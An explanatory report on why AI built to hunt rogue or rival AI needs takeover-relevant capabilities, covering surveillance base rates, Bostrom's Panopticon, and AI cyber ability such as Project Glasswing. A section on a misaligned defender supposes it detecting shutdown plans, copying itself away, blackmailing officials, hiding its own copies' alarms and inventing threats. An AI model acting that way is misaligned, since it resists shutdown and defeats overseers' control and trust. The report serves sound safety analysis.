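# Why AI built to defend against other AI needs the capabilities most dangerous if it is misaligned

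## The argument, its premises and its sources

A defender AI is an AI system that a government or company deploys to detect, stop or deter other AI systems. Its target may be a rogue AI, which no person or organisation controls, or a rival AI, which an adversary such as a hostile state controls. Writers on AI safety were discussing defender AIs by 2022, and researchers at American national-security institutions were doing so by 2025.

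An AI that can hunt down another powerful AI across the world's computer networks must itself be powerful and have broad access to those networks. If its goals turn out to be wrong, its makers will have built the kind of system they meant to defend against. The outcome they fear is takeover, in which an AI system gains control that humans cannot reverse.

### An example and some terms

Suppose an AI system copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's data centre. Within a week, copies are running in several countries on servers rented under false names. A national cyber-security agency deploys a defender AI to find and stop every copy.

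The case is invented, but officials have rehearsed a similar one. In October 2025 RAND, an American policy research organisation, described an exercise called *Infinite Potential*, in which players formed a mock National Security Council committee and advised the President on a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, with no known motive. One of the players' main needs was to work out who or what had attacked.

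The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, includes evidence on whether an AI could escape this way. It describes a laboratory study in which a model, given the chance, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. It also notes that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. This second finding is dated, because the report's chart of replication tests covers Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which newer models replaced some time ago.

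This report distinguishes between capability, access and authority, words that people often use loosely. Capability is what a system can do if it gets the chance, such as finding an unknown flaw in a server's software and using it to break in. Access is the data, tools, accounts and machines the system can reach. Authority is what the system is allowed to do without asking anyone. For example, the agency might let its defender AI scan a foreign server freely but require an officer's approval before it shuts one down.

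An agency can reduce a system's access and authority long after the system is built. Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a component only the access its task requires. Capability is harder to reduce, and some capabilities weaken the limits on access and authority. A system that is good at breaking into computers can obtain access that nobody granted it, which is presumably why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts any setting where a system has access or "can gain" it as dangerous.

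The argument concerns misalignment, which is different from misuse. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend. For example, a defender AI might keep control of servers it has seized because controlling servers has become one of its goals. If a minister instead orders the AI to read the opposition's mail and it obeys, that is misuse, because people directed it to do harm. Laws and courts can do something about the minister, but they can do much less about misalignment, which can arise even in an agency staffed entirely by honest people.

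### The argument in five steps

1. Others may deploy dangerous AI, however careful any one developer is.
2. Stopping dangerous AI takes certain capabilities and the authority to use them.
3. These are largely the capabilities and authority that takeover takes.
4. The purpose for which people build a system does not fix the goals it ends up with.
5. So a defender AI carries a high misalignment risk even when its makers mean well.

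The part of step 3 that concerns capabilities is the claim of capability overlap, and most of the dispute is about it. Step 4 has some direct experimental support. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Although they wanted it to collect coins and rewarded it only for that, it had learned to go to a location. An agency that trains its defender AI in exercises could make the same mistake with much more at stake, though a small game-playing agent is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would learn.

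Step 5 follows less directly from the earlier steps than the numbering suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has sufficient capability, it has a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and humans deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The report grades opportunity by how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. Whoever deploys a strong defender AI deliberately supplies both capability and opportunity. Safety then depends almost entirely on the AI's propensity, which is the condition developers find hardest to inspect.

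But steps 2 and 3 concern only how much damage a misaligned defender could do, not how likely it is to be misaligned. Someone who puts that chance at one in ten thousand can accept the first four steps and still reject the word "high", or accept it only because the possible loss is so large. Expert opinion varies that much. According to the report, some experts consider human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

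The argument also has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, every adequate defence needs takeover-level power. In the weak version, some defences need it, and each added power increases the harm a misaligned defender could do. A single adequate defence that needs less power would refute the strong version but not the weak one. The weak version gives the agency a reason to weigh the risk of each power it grants, but no general reason to do without a defender AI.

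How much power a defensive AI needs depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier at equal resources. The defender can be weaker than its attacker if, for example, a well-patched server can withstand a much stronger attacker, but it must be stronger if attacking is easier.

### Yudkowsky's case for the strong version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contributed most to the strong version of the argument. In 2022 he published a long numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and points 5 to 9 are relevant to defence.

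In point 5, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can solve the problem by building a system too weak to be dangerous. A sponge is very safe, he remarks, but building one does not stop a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes in point 6 that somebody has to use an AI to carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI models. He does not recommend doing this. He chose the example because he thought the real candidates could not be mentioned for political reasons, and because he considers it only a mild overestimate of the power required.

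In point 7 he claims that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI could perform while being too weak to threaten anyone. He argues, roughly, that if people could do the job with harmless software, they could do it now. They cannot, because other actors of about equal strength oppose them. They therefore need a system that works out things they could not have worked out themselves, and such a system is not weak enough to be safe. In point 8 he adds that skills extend beyond the task that required them, so nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. In point 9 he concludes that the builders will be running a system that could kill everybody and relying on its design to prevent that, much as the operators of a nuclear reactor rely on active upkeep to prevent a meltdown.

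Point 8 is the closest the list comes to an argument for capability overlap, and for some skills it is hard to dispute. A method for breaking into servers that host a rogue AI will also work on servers that host a hospital's records. Point 7 is less secure. It rests on a sketch of why we should not expect weak pivotal acts to exist and on the failure of Yudkowsky's circle to name one, but other writers have proposed candidates and alternatives.

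Yudkowsky also considers a much larger task than the one facing the agency in the example. He asks what it would take to stop everyone, everywhere, from building a catastrophic AI, while the agency wants to stop one AI that has already escaped. A much less powerful system may be enough for that, but other laboratories would still be building AI, and another system could escape the next year. His points therefore support the strong version considerably better if an adequate defence has to end the threat permanently than if it only has to contain incidents as they occur.

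### Karnofsky's list of uses

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, arrived at some of the same capabilities from a less pessimistic starting point. His *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022) imagines a leading AI company, "Magma", that expects to build world-changing AI within a year and worries that less cautious actors will follow. It then lists what Magma's systems could do about those actors, provided that the systems were reasonably safe.

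Much of Karnofsky's list is mild, such as using safe systems to find and patch security flaws before misaligned ones exploit them, to supply companies and governments with tools for spotting dangerous activity, and to compete with misaligned systems for money and influence. Even for these uses, he says the safe systems, along with the people and resources behind them, must be at least as powerful in total as the unsafe ones. Later items include technologies for enforcing agreements between states. AI systems could accumulate resources, detect violations, argue for good regulation and serve military ends, and he concedes that this category "brings many concerns of its own".

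Karnofsky's analysis of deployment, excerpted in the linkpost *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, places these uses in three phases. In the first, nobody yet has an AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. In the second, Magma has one, but others may still deploy dangerous systems. In the third, that danger has fallen very low and human misuse becomes the main worry. The harshest measures may come in either of the first two phases, if milder ones look inadequate and governments have to suppress dangerous projects. He suggests that AI systems might develop highly advanced surveillance, weapons and persuasion techniques to help governments do this.

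Karnofsky's wording allows for possibilities that the five-step argument tends to exclude. An AI that designs a surveillance tool for a government need not be the one that runs it, so it may need less access and authority than a defender that does everything itself. In his sequence, confidence in alignment also normally comes before the use of powerful AI for defence. He wants the systems to be honest and corrigible, meaning ready to let their legitimate operators correct them or shut them down. He therefore treats the risk in step 5 mostly as a reason to finish the alignment work first, although he allows that, as a last resort, it might be right to gamble on a system that could prove catastrophically misaligned.

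### How far the two lists match

If capability overlap holds, the capabilities on Karnofsky's list should also appear in an independent account of what makes AI uncontrollable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They are agentic capabilities (acting alone, planning and using tools), deception, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness (using information about itself and its circumstances), oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation.

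| Defensive use in Karnofsky | Counterpart in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|
| Persuasion, advocacy | Persuasion and theory of mind, both on the list |
| Resource accumulation | Partly autonomous replication, on the list |
| Surveillance, detecting violations | None on the list |
| Finding security flaws | Not on the list; the text treats offensive capability as a way of resisting shutdown |
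| Weapons, military applications | None on the list, beyond that same passage |

The report's list only partly matches the capabilities that Karnofsky's defensive uses require. Both include persuasion. Agentic capability also belongs in both, because every ambitious defensive use assumes it. The report's list omits breaking into computers and surveillance, though a defender needs surveillance before it can do anything else. It does include deception and oversight evasion, which none of Karnofsky's uses involve, and honesty is one of the properties he wants most.

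Part of the gap comes from the questions the two texts answer. The report is about how an AI gets free and stays free, which depends more on hiding than on seeking. Takeover requires more. An AI that means to keep control over people who resist it must find them, block their countermeasures and deal with rival AI systems, which is close to a defender's job. The report's list is also explicitly incomplete, and experts disagree on what combination or level of capability would be enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, partly fills the gap on cyber capabilities. It calls for continuous monitoring of systems with frontier-level hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in case they begin to power fully autonomous agents. It also repeats the judgement that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, but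 it cites the February report for this, so the two are not independent findings.

Defence researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory accept the threat without inferring step 2 from it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) treat a rogue AI as a danger on the scale of a hostile state, and one that existing doctrine overlooks because planners think about human enemies. Deterrence works on an adversary that weighs consequences and wants to avoid punishment. Sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs may have little effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. The three recommend disciplined monitoring, an isolated machine on which to study rogue AI, tighter secrecy about detection methods (which currently end up in the training data of the AI systems they are meant to catch), and trained teams with resources in place beforehand.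 None of these measures requires a defender AI. However, they also want AI agents running at great scale to discover what threats AI could create, so their programme still involves dangerous capabilities.

Vermeer discusses the agency's own plan in a 2025 RAND paper on ways to counter a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. He judges existing technical tools unlikely to work reliably. Measures that target the internet itself would badly disrupt society and would probably still miss some copies. A specialised "hunter/killer AI" would be more precise, but Vermeer calls the idea speculative, doubts it would beat a sophisticated opponent, and says it could bring new risks, including loss of control.

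## Surveillance: finding AI systems that are hidden or controlled by rivals

The agency in the example has to find an escaped copy before it can shut the copy down. The developer can describe the size of the missing weights and the hardware they need, but nobody can tell the agency which of the world's rented servers are running them.

### How the search works

The defender AI would draw on several kinds of records. Chip records show where a copy could run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments monitor shipments of high-end AI chips, keep inventories of them and upgrade their built-in software to report their location. Cloud companies' usage records show which customers use such chips heavily and when they started. Network traffic can reveal a transfer about the size of the model's weights, or regular contact between servers that have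 no obvious reason to communicate. Payment records can show who is paying to rent the chips. Human helpers' messages may show that a person opened an account or passed an identity check for an employer they never met.

Any one of these records can have an innocent explanation. Suppose an account in Finland received a very large file the night after the escape, as did many other accounts. But the prepaid card that paid for the Finnish account also paid for one in Brazil, which received a file of the same size, and a student registered both accounts under the same phone number for a fee. The defender AI links records by looking for shared details like the card and the phone number, and each link makes coincidence less likely. It can then trace the account to a cloud company, whose records show which machine the account uses. To find out what that machine is running, either the company can check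 or the defender AI can break in and look.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from openly available information, proposes a similar combination. It suggests monitoring AI systems' outputs, infrastructure spending and deployment together. This is only a hypothesis, and the study describes infrastructure traces as largely unexplored. It sorts these traces into closed, semi-open and open-source. Most of the useful records in the example are closed because banks, phone networks and cloud companies hold them, so the agency would need legal powers or secret access to get them.

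An agency looking for a hostile state's AI may already know which data centre the state is using, but no bank or cloud company there will help the agency. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that states can probably see each other's leading projects at present, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Learning what a rival's system can do, and what the state intends to do with it, takes espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues call the surveillance of rival projects a "wicked" problem, one that is open-ended and never stays solved. Barnett and Scher also point out that if states are to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, security at the main AI projects must be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival states to see in.

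### Ten rogue servers among ten million

Suppose that a copy could be running on any of 10 million server instances (rented virtual machines), and that ten of them are rogue. The defender AI has a detector that catches 99% of rogue instances and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. On average, it will flag 9.9 rogue instances and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

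Most alarms are false because the base rate is low, meaning that very few instances are rogue. Catching all ten would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the agency would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

Retesting the flagged instances with a different kind of evidence is usually easier. The table's figures are for tests that each catch 99% of the rogue instances that reach them.

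| Tests applied | Rogue instances flagged | Innocent instances flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9.9 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two tests with unrelated errors | 9.8 | about 10 | about half |
| Two tests, where the second clears only 90% of the innocent | 9.8 | about 1,000 | 1% |

A second test greatly reduces errors when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, which is why linking records is so effective. But the mistakes will often be related. A legitimate small company that trains models at night, pays in cryptocurrency and keeps its customers' names secret will look suspicious in both the traffic data and the payment data.

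This pushes the defender to collect more detailed and intrusive data. To clear the small company, the agency needs evidence that does not share the first test's weakness, such as who the customers are, what they write to each other and which programs they run. A single sweep could expose about 10,000 innocent customers to this scrutiny. The agency will also want their records from before the alarm, which it can get only if someone was already storing everyone's records.

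Some rogue systems may also be hard to observe from outside. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a study of intruder software controlled by a small language model, notes that such a program needs no outside service and so exchanges no traffic with a controller. The researchers inferred this from the design and did not plant the program on anyone's machine or test it against security products. They found that its mistakes, such as dead-end loops and repeated blocked attempts, were easy to spot in a record of its actions, but a defender needs data from inside the machine to get such a record.

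The strength of the push depends on what the agency does after an alarm. 10,000 false alarms would be a disaster if it shuts down every flagged server, but only a nuisance if it asks the cloud company to repeat the customer's identity check, and then nobody has to read anyone's messages. A copy with a human helper might pass the check, so the agency would still need something stronger for the remaining cases, though there would probably be far fewer of them.

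### What a misaligned defender could do with the same access

Suppose the agency builds all of this, and the defender AI has acquired the goal of keeping the servers it has seized.

A misaligned defender would get early warning of any plan to shut it down. Its overseers would have to email each other, arrange a meeting and ask the cloud company which machines it runs on. The defender would detect this planning because it searches for rogue AI by looking for messages about AI systems and unusual activity in data centres. It might then have days to copy itself elsewhere or think of a reason why the agency still needs it.

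It could also use its overseers' messages and working hours to learn who approves requests without reading them, who checks the logs and who is on leave. Because it reads private messages and payments to find human helpers, it would also come across officials' affairs, debts and crimes, and could threaten to expose them.

Finally, the defender AI would largely control what the agency believes is happening. If an analyst needs two hours for each alarm, the 10,000 false alarms from one sweep would keep ten analysts busy for a year. The agency will therefore let the AI discard most alarms and forward the rest. If it discards a real one, nobody is likely to notice, because nobody else is looking at the same data. It could hide its own copies by discarding the alarms they trigger. It could also report a rogue AI that does not exist and ask for more access to fight it.

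Some of these advantages are easier to take away than others. The agency can keep its overseers' messages off every network that the defender searches, and it can strip names from data until an investigation needs them. The defender's control over what people believe is harder to remove, because the agency used an AI to handle more alarms than people could check. The agency could plant dummy rogue servers to test whether the defender reports them, but a capable system might recognise the dummies.

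An AI system that could read everything but couldn't change anything would still be far from able to take over. Even blackmail requires a way to contact the victim. Surveillance is therefore a less direct example of capability overlap than a skill such as breaking into computers. It mostly makes other capabilities more dangerous. For example, a defensive AI with this much data would be better at situational awareness and oversight evasion, which are both on the list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

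### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for mass surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

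He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

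Bostrom's central example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method. A ban on the materials would fail because they are everywhere, and deterrence would fail with people who do not mind dying. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people today. That leaves preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to stop an attack while somebody is still preparing it.

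Bostrom illustrates this kind of surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the system relays the feed to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

He concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people guarded and bland. A state that built the system but left it switched off would still risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He takes that option seriously because a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, while the system would take years to build. His conclusion is more modest than its reputation, since he says only that the hypothesis gives *a* reason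 to want more surveillance. He does not say that this reason outweighs the others, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

The base-rate problem comes up in his paper, where he predicts that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With a single test, the detector described above would produce ten times as many false positives for each correct detection.

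The harms Bostrom lists come from people misusing the system. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of misuse, saying that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. The dispute over whether armed forces may use AI for domestic surveillance is about misuse too. But Bostrom's Panopticon also relies on AI to decide which feeds reach an officer and to help monitor the officers so that they do not abuse their position. If that AI were misaligned, it would know a lot about its overseers and would choose what they saw.

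His argument applies only partly to rogue AI. One overlooked case may be enough here too, because, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out, there is no single off switch once an AI agent is copying itself from machine to machine. The Panopticon would be good at catching people who help such an AI, but it would be poor at catching an AI without human helpers, because a tag around someone's neck cannot record a rented server with nobody sitting in front of it.

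The forum essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* disputes Bostrom's premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we need not assume technological development will continue. The first argument is weaker for AI, because a misaligned system can escape without any human wanting a catastrophe.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, instead proposes mapping which technologies lead to which, so that people can identify the dangerous ones in advance. He also argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people, an effect he names after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, mass surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. A novel is thin evidence, but the idea is plausible, and people embittered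 by surveillance might be the easiest for a rogue AI to recruit.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that Bostrom's paper uncritically embraces the logic of security, and they ask who gets to define "humanity" and what threatens it. They also draw on Cremer and Kemp's criticism that Bostrom would take emergency measures against the mere conditions that make a threat possible. The agency faces a practical version of the question of who defines the threat, because someone has to define "rogue" for the defender AI. A definition that covers any unregistered model, for instance, would put many hobbyists under investigation.

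Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) is the most sympathetic of the critiques. Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but dislikes the Panopticon, so he asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", with very strong guarantees that it protects people's liberties while still catching catastrophic acts. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance has little outside oversight, since this leaves obvious room for improvement. He suggests working on provably beneficial surveillance instead of provably safe AI, partly because surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing. But the two problems seem hard to separate. A surveillance system that can find highly capable AI will probably need highly capable AI to run it, and its guarantees would then depend on that AI being safe.

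### Watching chips instead of people

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures in the riskiest fields. In biology, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor chips and the companies that rent them out.

With a chip registry, the agency would know where the world's AI chips are and whether any have gone missing. This could expose a smuggler's secret data centre, but not the copies in the example, because they are running on chips that ordinary cloud companies own and have registered.

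Monitoring for large training runs has a similar gap. If it works, it is because thousands of chips in use together are hard to hide, but Barnett and Scher warn that frontier training may not always need so many. In May 2025, they still listed two research questions about which computing power governments would need to monitor and how they could monitor even the part they know about. An escaped model has already been trained, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training. Monitoring would help detect an attempt by the copies to train a more powerful successor, which would be valuable, but it would not tell the agency where the copies are.

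Privacy-preserving checks come closer. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before a surveillance system can operate, and each user sees only the information they legitimately need. In the example, a cloud company might check whether any customer is storing a file that matches the missing weights, and tell the agency only yes or no. Such a check could find a small copy, but it would miss one that had altered its own weights or one on a hacked office computer. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to such systems, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

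Dangerous copies are far easier to find if they can run only on powerful machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. If only 10,000 of the 10 million instances were powerful enough to run the escaped model, the agency could check just those with the same detector. It would get about ten false alarms alongside the ten real ones, without anyone reading messages. A chip registry is useful in this case because the agency can use it to identify which machines to ignore.

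Smaller models make hidden AI systems harder to find. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes self-spreading software that relies on a model small enough to run on one GPU. Earlier researchers had dismissed such models as too weak to pose much of this kind of threat. Because the worm runs on machines it has broken into, its operator doesn't have to rent computers or pass an identity check. Neither a chip registry nor monitoring for large training runs would reveal it.

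The owners of those machines may be better placed to find it than any central agency. In *Tiny Enough to Break In*, the intruder program used at most 0.31% of a processor and 47 megabytes of memory, but those figures exclude the language model itself, whose computing load the researchers expect to be far more conspicuous on a victim's machine. An owner who noticed a computer working hard for no apparent reason could report only that and keep everything else private. Many owners would never look, so some copies would survive that a defender AI with access to every machine might have caught, but no single system would hold everyone's records.

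## Cyber operations: finding flaws, entering systems and disabling them

Suppose the agency has traced one of the copies to a rented server in Finland. If the cloud company cooperates, an employee can switch the machine off without anyone having to break in. The agency needs offensive skill when it can't get that kind of cooperation. The company might refuse, a hostile state might own the machine, or the copy might be running on thousands of hacked office computers whose owners nobody can reach in time.

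Most cyber defence happens earlier than this and is much less aggressive. Defenders look for vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an intruder could use, and write patches to remove them. An exploit is a working method of attack through such a flaw. A defender AI that helped patch the world's software would leave an escaped copy with fewer machines to break into.

### Six defensive tasks

Defensive tasks differ greatly in how much offensive ability they need.

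| Task | What the defender AI does | Offensive ability it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing safer code | Writes new software with fewer flaws, or rewrites old software | Knowledge of common mistakes |
| Patching | Finds flaws in existing software and repairs them | Finding flaws, without using them |
| Proving that a flaw can be exploited | Builds an attack on a test machine to show that the flaw is dangerous | Writing exploits |
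| Attacking one's own network | Breaks into the agency's systems with permission, to find weak points | Planning and carrying out a whole intrusion |
| Searching other people's networks | Enters machines without their owners' help to look for a copy | The same, on unfamiliar systems and without alerting the copy |
| Disabling a hostile system | Stops the copy and prevents it from returning | The same, against an opponent that resists, perhaps on many machines at once |

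An organisation can write safer code, patch software, prove that flaws exist and stage attacks entirely on machines it owns. To search other people's networks or disable a hostile system, it has to enter machines whose owners have not agreed to it.

### Where defence and attack become the same skill

When a defender AI only searches for flaws, it shares just that step with an attacker, who still has most of the work to do after finding one. When the defender must also prove that a flaw can be exploited, it needs the same skill as the attacker. A test attack on the agency's own network requires nearly the same capability as a break-in at a hospital, though the two differ in access and authority.

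*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a proof-of-concept, which shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a flaw, from an exploit that does harm. It reports how several models performed on ExploitBench, a test built around 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Every model could trigger the flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, gained full control of the engine in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so in any case with the same set-up. Cheng and most of the colleagues who ran the tests work for Anthropic, but the academics who built ExploitBench checked the results.

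The programmer who maintains a piece of software can often fix a flaw after seeing the program crash. A defender AI that only patches flaws could therefore do without much of the skill that sets Mythos Preview apart.

In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, programs found, exploited and patched flaws in seconds with no human involved. DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge rewarded finding and repairing flaws in real open-source software, without requiring a working attack. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, with a patch rate of 68%. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but the results on real flaws suggest that automated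 patching is useful even without exploits.

Exploits are still valuable to a defender because they save people time. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), attributes Mythos's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit confirms that a flaw is real. Two companies that used the model, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, also found that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, so they knew which minor flaws to fix first. A defender that couldn't write exploits could still patch flaws, but its programmers would spend longer on reports that turned out to be wrong or unimportant.

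Anthropic divides the work in a similar place when it grants customers access. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), nobody needs special approval to review code or patch known flaws. The Defense Access tier covers checking whether a suspected flaw is real and how serious it is. Exploit development and authorised attacks on networks require Red Team Access, and a third tier, Specialized Access, covers tests on critical systems such as power grids. So the company thinks it practical to separate confirming a flaw from exploiting it. But it does this by adjusting its safeguards, and all three tiers include the same models with the same underlying capability.

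Defenders sometimes need the opposite of an offensive skill. Intruders try to stay hidden in a network, so defenders need to detect them. Developers could train an AI to do this using records of past break-ins, without giving it much practice at hiding. But the AI would need to hide if the agency sent it into a machine controlled by a rogue copy, because the copy might flee or fight back if it noticed.

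### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, a model that can be used for both defence and attack. The company decided not to release the model to the general public because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

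The model found flaws that years of checking had missed. One was 27 years old and would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

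Repairs lagged far behind. Anthropic had also searched over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its update gives these figures for serious flaws:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Timing explains some of the gap. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most had received their reports recently. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers made without announcing them. But it concedes that the shortage was real. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found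 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reports on the same date.

Companies that own their code can patch it faster. Anthropic's update says business customers used an ordinary public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Microsoft's September 2026 software update fixed about 972 flaws, a record, according to a post collected in Schneier's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026).

While repair is the bottleneck, making a defender AI better at finding flaws does little for defence and mostly lengthens the list of unfixed flaws. In May, Anthropic held 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. A misaligned defender AI with a similar list would have hundreds of ways into other people's computers, and it could delay reporting the flaws it wanted to keep for itself. The agency could deny it access to the list after it files each finding, but this would help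 only a little, because an AI that found a flaw once can probably find it again.

### Schneier's doubts

In an April 2026 post, *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "very much a PR play" and pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older and cheaper public models. In June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complained that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures. He adds in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that the restricted release may have suited Anthropic anyway, since the model is very expensive to run and the company does not seem to have the resources to offer it to everyone.

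The evidence partly supports him on finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had greatly increased spending on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

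*Code-Augur* (2026) connected DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download, to its own software for finding flaws. For $1.39, the combination found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had originally reported. This is weaker evidence than an original discovery, because the researchers already knew that the library contained a serious flaw. By November 2026, however, *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software flaws, reported that downloadable models find and confirm flaws at expert level without human help. It found much less independent evidence about patching.

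Schneier's doubts about exploits are narrower. He accepts that the new models write effective exploits without human involvement. He says the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be about as capable as Mythos Preview, but that comparison may rest on an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI says the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. It estimates that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI cyber ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

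If Schneier is right about finding flaws, a defender can do a lot of patching with models that are already public. That counts against the strong version of the argument, at least for patching, because the defender would gain little capability that rogue and rival AI systems lack. Schneier also thinks defenders currently have an advantage, since finding a flaw to fix it is easier for an AI than finding and exploiting it. He expects this advantage to shrink as stronger models become public.

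### Training one skill without the other

Anthropic's experience suggests that an agency would struggle to buy a model that is very good at patching but cannot attack. The company attributes Mythos Preview's cyber ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, Anthropic did not train the model for cyber work, and the ability emerged as the model became more autonomous and better at reasoning about code. If so, a developer who builds a model to excel at programming will also make it good at breaking into systems, much as Yudkowsky's red-car driver can also drive blue cars.

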